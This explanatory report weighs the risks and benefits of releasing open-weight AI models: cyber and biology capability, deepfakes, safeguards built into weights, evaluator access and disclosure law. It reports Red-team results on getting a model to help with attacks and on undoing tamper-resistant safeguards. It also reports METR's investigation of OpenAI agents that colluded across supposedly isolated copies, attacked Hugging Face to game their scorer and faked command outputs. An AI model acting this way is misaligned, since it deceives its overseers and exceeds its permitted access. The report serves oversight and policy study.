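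One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, during which the researcher gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that combined them to read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

Fasano and colleagues tested the safeguards with simple techniques for getting the model to cooperate with simulated attacks. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The technique that always worked was to use an altered copy of the model, which an outsider couldn't do with Claude because it requires the weights. The simulation ran no code, so it measured whether the model would help, not whether the attacks would have succeeded.

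Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and usually cost more. A finding that open weights are dangerous may help it keep customers and influence regulation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how sceptics had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. But organisations that don't sell rival models also found that GLM-5.3 was good at attacking software. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most capable open-weight model in this field and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models.

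Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and at first got a very different result. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, less than its predecessor, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The institute then found in the records that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers changed three settings in the harness, it averaged 8.34 points, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none.

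If a developer had relied on the first result, it would have published the weights of a model much more dangerous than it believed. A company that makes the same mistake with a hosted model can add safeguards when it finds out.

The scores may also overstate the danger. ExploitBench uses known flaws, which the model may have read about in training, and tests the JavaScript engine without the browser's other protections. The security company Irregular found signs of such memorisation when it asked GLM-5.3 to spot flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In a separate test on simulated networks, the model refused nothing but completed only three of 13 attack scenarios, though this was still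 the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Z.ai's own figures show a larger gap with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen. In a six-hour test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

### Have attackers used it?

On 6 October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that the warnings had been wrong. GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the model that had caused alarm in April, and more than a month after its release nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thought even an accidental release of Mythos Preview would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

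Later that month, researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, and reports of hacking increased. People called it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for what was coming. He pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site.

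We can learn little about GLM-5.3 in particular from Black October. People often disclose flaws so that others can fix them, and they may have found these flaws with closed models or without AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud systems they had hijacked, which is more direct evidence that criminals use such models. The reports don't show how much damage the attackers did, or whether they could have done it without the models.

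The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that there were none. Lambert notes that most documented attacks involving AI used closed models, but this is partly because closed developers can see misuse and report it. When an attacker runs a model privately, investigators may find the stolen data without learning which model helped. Closed models may therefore look worse than open ones, much as open datasets look worse than secret ones because outsiders can search them.

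Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, expects attackers to avoid closed models because the companies monitor their use, but he still favours releasing more open weights. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He adds that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation. If so, open models probably matter most by helping less skilled attackers and by letting skilled teams attack more targets at once.

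### How far open models trail in cyber capability

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found these two models comparable. The higher figure comes from a simulated network of about 20 company computers, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and none had staff defending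 them.

AISI did not try to predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench about five months later, which is within the estimated range.

The gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards. How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the fixes. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote an exploit for an already published flaw for $20.40, so anyone who puts off an update for months is at risk. The gap also doesn't measure how dangerous open models are. Even if it stayed at six months permanently, open models would reach each level of danger six months after closed ones did.

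Open models can also be cheaper for making many attempts. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker with many possible targets might prefer 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro to one with a Claude model for about the same price.

### Biological weapons

The evidence that AI could help someone make a biological weapon comes from tests, not from recorded attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked models and virologists how to solve problems in laboratory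 work. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

A good score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could carry out the work. The novice would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid getting caught. But open weights remove one barrier, the filters that a hosted service can apply to questions about biology.

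OpenAI tested what harm gpt-oss could make possible before releasing its weights in 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology tasks. It still did worse than o3, and at most slightly better than open-weight models that people could already download. Developers have released much stronger open models since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. AISI's estimate of the gap can't be used to assess their biology capability, because it covers only cyber capability.

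### Sexual images of real people

The harm from deepfakes is well documented, and much of it involves open weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image generators that people had fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Most were based on open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% depicted women, from celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many of the versions were evidently meant for making sexual images without consent.

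The study shows people using the abilities that open weights provide to alter a model, share the result, and make images with it where no company could see them. The number of downloads doesn't measure how many victims or images there were, and some users may have had harmless purposes.

Offenders use the same abilities to abuse children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery online, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal. Some offenders had fine-tuned open models on pictures of real victims to produce new images of them.

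Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent this kind of harm. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's hosted model Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real women. xAI restricted the feature in January, only after many people had been harmed, but it could change the model for every user at once. When Stability AI made later versions of Stable Diffusion worse at producing sexual images, people could keep using the old ones.

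### Defences built into the weights

A developer that can't control a model after release can try to make the weights themselves safer, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered out text useful for making biological weapons. They used a keyword search to find suspicious documents and a classifier to judge them. This filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

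Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of dangerous biology, and they did about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier defences added after training. An attacker would also need to find the right text, which is harder than removing a refusal.

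The defence failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models could understand and use it, so an attacker who gave one the right documents or a search tool would regain some of the lost ability. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing one, and few developers would publish a model that can't program.

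Another approach is to make the model resist tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks while training a model, and adjusted the weights so that the attacks would fail. They report that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) broke through them by making small changes to the attack setup. Che and colleagues also tested this method in their experiments on suppressed biology knowledge, and found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best of the defences they tested.

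Attackers have the advantage because the developer has to choose its defence before release, while attackers can then study it for as long as they like and try again whenever they fail. A defence that has survived only its inventors' attacks has not been tested very hard.

Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio have studied modular training, which keeps dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model. When the model trains on documents labelled as dangerous, only a reserved set of weights changes. The developer deletes those weights before publishing the model, much as Ai2 can remove a data owner's module from FlexOlmo. The developer could also keep the complete version for vetted users, without training two models.

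Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this at Anthropic in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They tried to remove one language from a model trained on stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some documents were mislabelled, the method removed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering did. No filter finds everything, and the reserved weights tend to absorb some of what the labels miss. Restoring the biology by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did with a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

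Fine-tuning still eventually restored the removed knowledge. The Wikipedia model also had only 254 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GLM-5.3. Biology is easier to label than the small part of it that would help someone make a weapon. Deleting the weights also wouldn't stop an attacker from supplying the missing facts in a prompt, which was how the filtered models failed.

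## Can a closed model be overseen without being released?

The main alternative to release is structured access. A developer might let chosen testers fine-tune a model on its servers, use a version without trained refusals, or read training records at its offices.

Structured access satisfies the accountability argument only if the overseers are independent of the developer, have enough access to answer their questions, are free to publish what they find, and can require the developer to make changes. Publishing the weights meets only some of these conditions, because anyone who downloads a model can examine it and publish the results but can't require its developer to change anything.

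### Government testers

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), government institutes that have since been renamed, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. They measured only what the model could do in certain fields, and called their results preliminary and partial. They said that anyone judging how dangerous the model was would also have to consider factors the tests didn't cover.

Companies voluntarily let both institutes test their models, and neither institute can block a release. The institutes' findings can still lead to changes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute, by then renamed CAISI, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

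It is harder to find out what access American testers now get. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, the public can't check how long before a release the testers see a model, whether they get a version without safeguards, or who decides what they may publish.

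A government tester can be independent of AI companies but still answer to politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Such an arrangement would make it easier for the White House to influence the centre's staff if it wanted to help one company or punish another, though this doesn't show that anyone altered a test result.

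### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to assess how the models had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms:

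- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.
- **Access.** They read records of about 1,300 runs, including the models' private reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.
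- **Money.** METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general terms. It let METR quote 30 passages of the models' reasoning word for word. METR stated that, except where its report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The investigators found that about 1,200 copies of the models, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of the copies joined the attack. Many had been given hacking problems that were impossible to solve in the required way, and they worked together to find a way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and secondarily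 to find answers. In about 7% of the records, the models had faked the output of some of their own commands, though METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique.

People outside OpenAI could not have discovered this by testing its products. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never intended to release. The company also said the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

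OpenAI first gave METR's investigators about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 records, chosen by a simpler search for any model that had used the message store. METR probably had some leverage because it could have published its complaint about the missing data.

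But three people couldn't read all this material in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. The model made mistakes that they sometimes took a long time to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

METR also admitted that it needs good relations with AI companies. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Disclosing this is to METR's credit, but readers still can't tell what the investigators would have written if the law had required OpenAI to let them in.

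METR accepted another kind of dependence for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered four companies. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), companies could redact claims based on their private information but had no right to approve the final text. Any company could also withdraw silently, and METR would then have treated it as though it had never taken part. The company with the worst results would have the strongest reason to withdraw, so the report could make the industry look safer than it is.

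### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about a month after METR published its findings. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October. A week later, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) gave both sides' accounts.

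OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its work required a high degree of trust and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what they had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

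Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, even to a safety organisation. But evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and METR's investigators had relied on talking to nine of them. If staff believe a conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably say less, whatever OpenAI's real reason was. The three researchers feared this had already begun.

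### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. A model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally, as the prototype at OpenAI did. Some risks also depend on company procedures that no test of the model alone can check, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

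In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to this and called on its rivals to do the same. He compared it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that included independent audits. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the arrangement self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

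In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it didn't publish the information itself because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The company can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The arrangement hasn't prevented METR from publishing something awkward for Anthropic. METR has since published a report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, which led to calls for new regulation.

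OpenAI's version is more limited. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. METR may set its own priorities, but only within its examination of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone could detect it.

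*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publishing its results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

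In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that this falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat, and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This restriction may matter more after the dismissals, because an employee with a serious concern may not want the company to know about it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

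Better access wouldn't make the evaluators independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a real check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accounting rules would probably disqualify an auditor with ties like these. The comparison is fair, but few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and strict rules might exclude many of the best evaluators.

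A large professional firm has different conflicts of interest. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture can supply far more staff than METR, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which could make it reluctant to alarm them. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A levy on all developers, paid to a body that assigns evaluators, would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient evaluator.

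### Testers nobody invited

Researchers the company hasn't chosen have to work as ordinary users, and the terms of service often prohibit the tests they want to run. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb looks much like someone who wants the instructions. The company may close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for people who test a company's models in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly. The company would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for that testing (a technical safe harbour). Companies could distinguish researchers from other users by letting a trusted body such as a university vet them in advance, or by offering a fair appeal after a ban. Either method would reduce the company's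 power to choose only friendly testers.

Many companies already promised not to sue people who report conventional computer security flaws, but these promises often didn't cover testing whether a model gives racist answers or dangerous advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to support an exemption that would have protected such research from claims under the rules against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over their own services, not copyright law.

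Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, signatories with the most capable models promise to give enough outside evaluators free access, and not to retaliate legally or technically over their tests or what they publish. The evaluators must follow rules such as not misusing private data, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The code protects evaluators whom companies have admitted, so it is less useful to someone testing a model from an ordinary account.

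### What the law requires developers to disclose

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers name the main public and private datasets, state whether they used customers' data or AI-generated text, and list the most heavily scraped websites. Large developers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. An author could learn from the summary that a developer had scraped the site hosting her stories, but not whether it had used a particular story.

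Open-source models are only partly exempt. Their developers can skip some of the technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they must still publish the data summary. The Act's definition of open source requires public weights and a free licence but not public training data, so it covers many models that this report calls open-weight. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

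California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics that include the datasets' sources or owners, roughly how much data they contain, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. The law applies to models released since 2022 and has no general exemption for small companies or open weights (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

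The first disclosures were vague. OpenAI listed broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and did not distinguish between its systems. xAI's summary was similarly broad. An illustrator would learn very little from either disclosure about whether the company had used her drawings.

xAI sued California in December 2025, even before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company argues that California is violating its right to free speech by forcing it to describe how it builds Grok, that the law is too vague, and that even a partial list of sources would tell rivals what to collect. California replies that these are factual statements about a product, which help people compare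 AI systems and see where biases may come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, which is notable because the institute exists to defend free speech.

In March a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win its challenge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

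If California accepts summaries as vague as OpenAI's, companies can comply while revealing few trade secrets, but the public will learn very little. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's objection.

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers safety rather than data. The largest frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

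SB 53 doesn't require an outside evaluation, and companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. It does protect certain safety employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. SB 53 wouldn't protect an employee who took the same concern to METR.

### Who can make a developer change something?

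| Overseer | Independent of the developer? | Enough access? | Free to publish? | Able to force a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers in the US and UK | Yes, but not necessarily of politicians | Depends on each agreement | Depends on each agreement | No |
| METR inside Anthropic | Partly | Probably, while Anthropic allows it | Yes, apart from redactions | No |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Partly | For narrow questions | Yes, with more restrictions | No |
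| Uninvited testers | Yes | Rarely | Yes, but they risk a ban | No |
| California | Yes | To summaries and incident reports | Partly | It can fine companies for breaking disclosure and safety-plan rules |
| European Commission | Yes | It can demand access to a model | Partly | Yes |

Most of these overseers have to rely on persuasion or bad publicity. That can work, as when OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI had found, but it works best when a repair is cheap and the company agrees there is a problem. Amodei's comparison with banking fails here because a bank can't make its supervisor leave, and the supervisor can order the bank to stop doing something dangerous.

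The European Commission has powers closer to a bank regulator's. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to examine it, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. But the AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the prototype that attacked Hugging Face would probably have been outside the Commission's powers. METR could investigate it only because OpenAI agreed.

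## How are the benefits of release weighed against the risks?

Most proposals for deciding whether to publish a model's weights compare what would happen with the release to what would happen without it. Listing possible misuses isn't enough, because almost any capable model will help some criminals, as search engines and chemistry textbooks do.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk, which they adapted from computer security. It has six steps:

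1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the harm, how someone would cause it, and who that person is. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malicious programs need separate analyses.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** How often does this harm happen without open models?
3. **List the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
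4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Do open models make the harm more common or more serious, given those defences?
5. **Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.** Open models may themselves help with this.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

An open model can write fraudulent emails, for example, but scammers have always written their own, and email filters can catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. The added risk may therefore be small even if the model writes them very well.

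The fourth step depends on what the analyst compares the release with. An open model may add a lot of risk compared with having no AI at all, but it adds less compared with a closed model whose safeguards criminals can already get around.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats in 2024. They judged that open models added little to the risk from software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use the same models on their own systems, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models for this. They saw considerable added risk from sexual images made without consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open models let people with no skill make them of a particular person, sometimes on a phone. They thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, and more feasible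 to crack down on versions tailored to making these images.

They also found that six of the seven earlier studies of misuse they checked had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. The studies could still be right, but they didn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk. People who disagreed about open models had often been answering different parts of the question.

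The judgement about security flaws is out of date. It relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 has since put both in doubt. There is also more evidence of attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn using an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. To count this as marginal risk, an analyst would still have to show that the attacker couldn't have done as much with a closed model or older tools. But the method works well when such things change, because the analyst can see which step to redo.

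Kapoor and colleagues stress that their method can't determine whether a model should be released. It doesn't weigh the benefits against the risks or account for what people lose if the developer keeps the model closed, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### Small increases that add up

If regulators judge each release only by the risk it adds, the total risk can keep growing. The OECD's *AI openness* calls this the "boiling frog" effect: people gradually come to tolerate more harm if each comparison starts from a more dangerous world than the last. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a disastrous attack is 1% a year, and regulators allow any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. Ten releases that each add the maximum allowed would raise the chance to 3% a year.

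Competition makes this worse, because a developer can argue that its model adds little risk when a rival has published something similar, and the rival can say the same about its next model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Each developer may be right that its own release adds little risk, even though the releases together have made the world more dangerous.

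The OECD responds by keeping marginal risk as one part of a broader assessment. In the invented example, regulators could also cap the total chance at 2%, which would stop the sixth release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes "red lines", outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other models can do. It also recommends that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases means the threshold should change. Limits would be lower for open weights than for hosted models, and developers would have to judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a skilled, well-funded team could make from it.

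Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3. Their framework partly brings back the original problem because it recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. If the frontier moves quickly, such models can still be very dangerous. The rule would also suit Z.ai, whose models usually trail the best American ones. The red lines guard against the problem only if developers check them first.

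A fixed cap has a weakness too. Blocking a model that exceeds it achieves very little once similar models have been published, so the cap has to take effect before the first such release, when there is the least evidence of harm.

### Testing before a release that nobody can undo

A developer can delay publishing its model but can't take it back once it's published. This favours testing first, though only up to a point, as another invented example shows.

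Suppose that the public would lose 6 units of benefit if a developer delayed a release by six months for testing. Releasing the model now adds a 2% chance of a harm of 1,000 units, so the expected harm is 20 units. Testing would reduce the expected harm by half, or 10 units. Since 10 is more than 6, the developer should wait. But if the added chance is only 1%, testing reduces the expected harm by 5 units, which is less than the benefit lost by waiting, so the developer should release the model now.

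In general, delay is better when

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the added chance of the harm, *s* is the share of it that testing would prevent, *H* is its size and *C* is the cost of the delay. With these numbers the choice changes at *p* = 1.2%. Changing the other figures can also reverse it:

| Added chance of harm | What testing achieves | Units saved | Better choice if delay costs 6 |
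|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Prevents half | 10 | Delay |
| 1% | Prevents half | 5 | Release |
| 2% | Prevents a quarter | 5 | Release |
| 2% | Prevents half, but there is an even chance that a rival's release will cause the same harm anyway | 5 | Release |

Nobody has measured these figures well. Tests show what a model can do, but the chance that someone will use it to cause a disaster also depends on how many people want to, how competent they are and who might stop them. No test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance of something that has never happened. People who agree about what a model can do may therefore still disagree about whether to release it.

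The developer of a hosted model has less need to choose between early benefit and protection. It can launch now, gain the 6 units, and add a filter or withdraw the model as soon as problems appear. If that would also prevent half of the harm, the public gets both. A developer that publishes weights loses this option, so it has to do more of its checking before release.

But waiting isn't always the cautious choice. Two six-month delays would lose 12 units of benefit to avoid 10 units of harm. Some of that lost benefit may itself be harm, if defenders like Hugging Face's staff have to work without a capable model in the meantime. The tests also have to be good, unlike Japan's first test of GLM-5.3.

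A single developer can't solve the problem in the last row of the table. If each developer expects its rivals to publish anyway, each has a reason to publish without waiting, and nobody tests. A rule that made them all wait would raise the saving back to 10 units.

### Why privacy resists such sums

Adding everyone's gains and losses together, as in the delay example, is much harder to defend when the harm is a loss of privacy. Suppose a developer publishes a dataset that gives a million people a benefit of 1 unit each. A hundred others lose 1,000 units each because employers or former partners find details of their health in it. The net gain is 900,000 units, but the hundred people bear all the harm and never agreed to it.

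Neither the victims of a cyberattack nor the people whose details are in a published dataset have consented. But almost everyone who uses a computer runs some risk of an attack and shares in the benefits of better software. The risk from a published dataset falls on the particular people whose details are in it, and no criminal is needed to expose them because the developer has already disclosed the details. Sexual deepfakes are an intermediate case. A criminal or bully makes the image, but nearly all the victims are women, and many people who enjoy using image generators run little risk of being targeted.

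When a project benefits many people but harms a few, the usual remedies are to ask the few for permission or to compensate them. A developer can't easily do either for people whose data was scraped, because it often doesn't know who they are, and they may never learn that they were harmed. This is a good reason to spend money on redaction and secure access, which reduce the harm, before arguing that the total benefit is large enough to justify release.

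Other public interests can outweigh privacy. Courts publish the names of people they convict, for example, and few people think they should stop. But legislatures and judges make the rules for this, with exceptions for children and some victims. An AI company has no comparable authority to decide whose privacy should be outweighed.

A developer can add marginal risk by publishing a résumé that was already online. The existing risk, which is the second of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, depends on how hard the résumé was to find.

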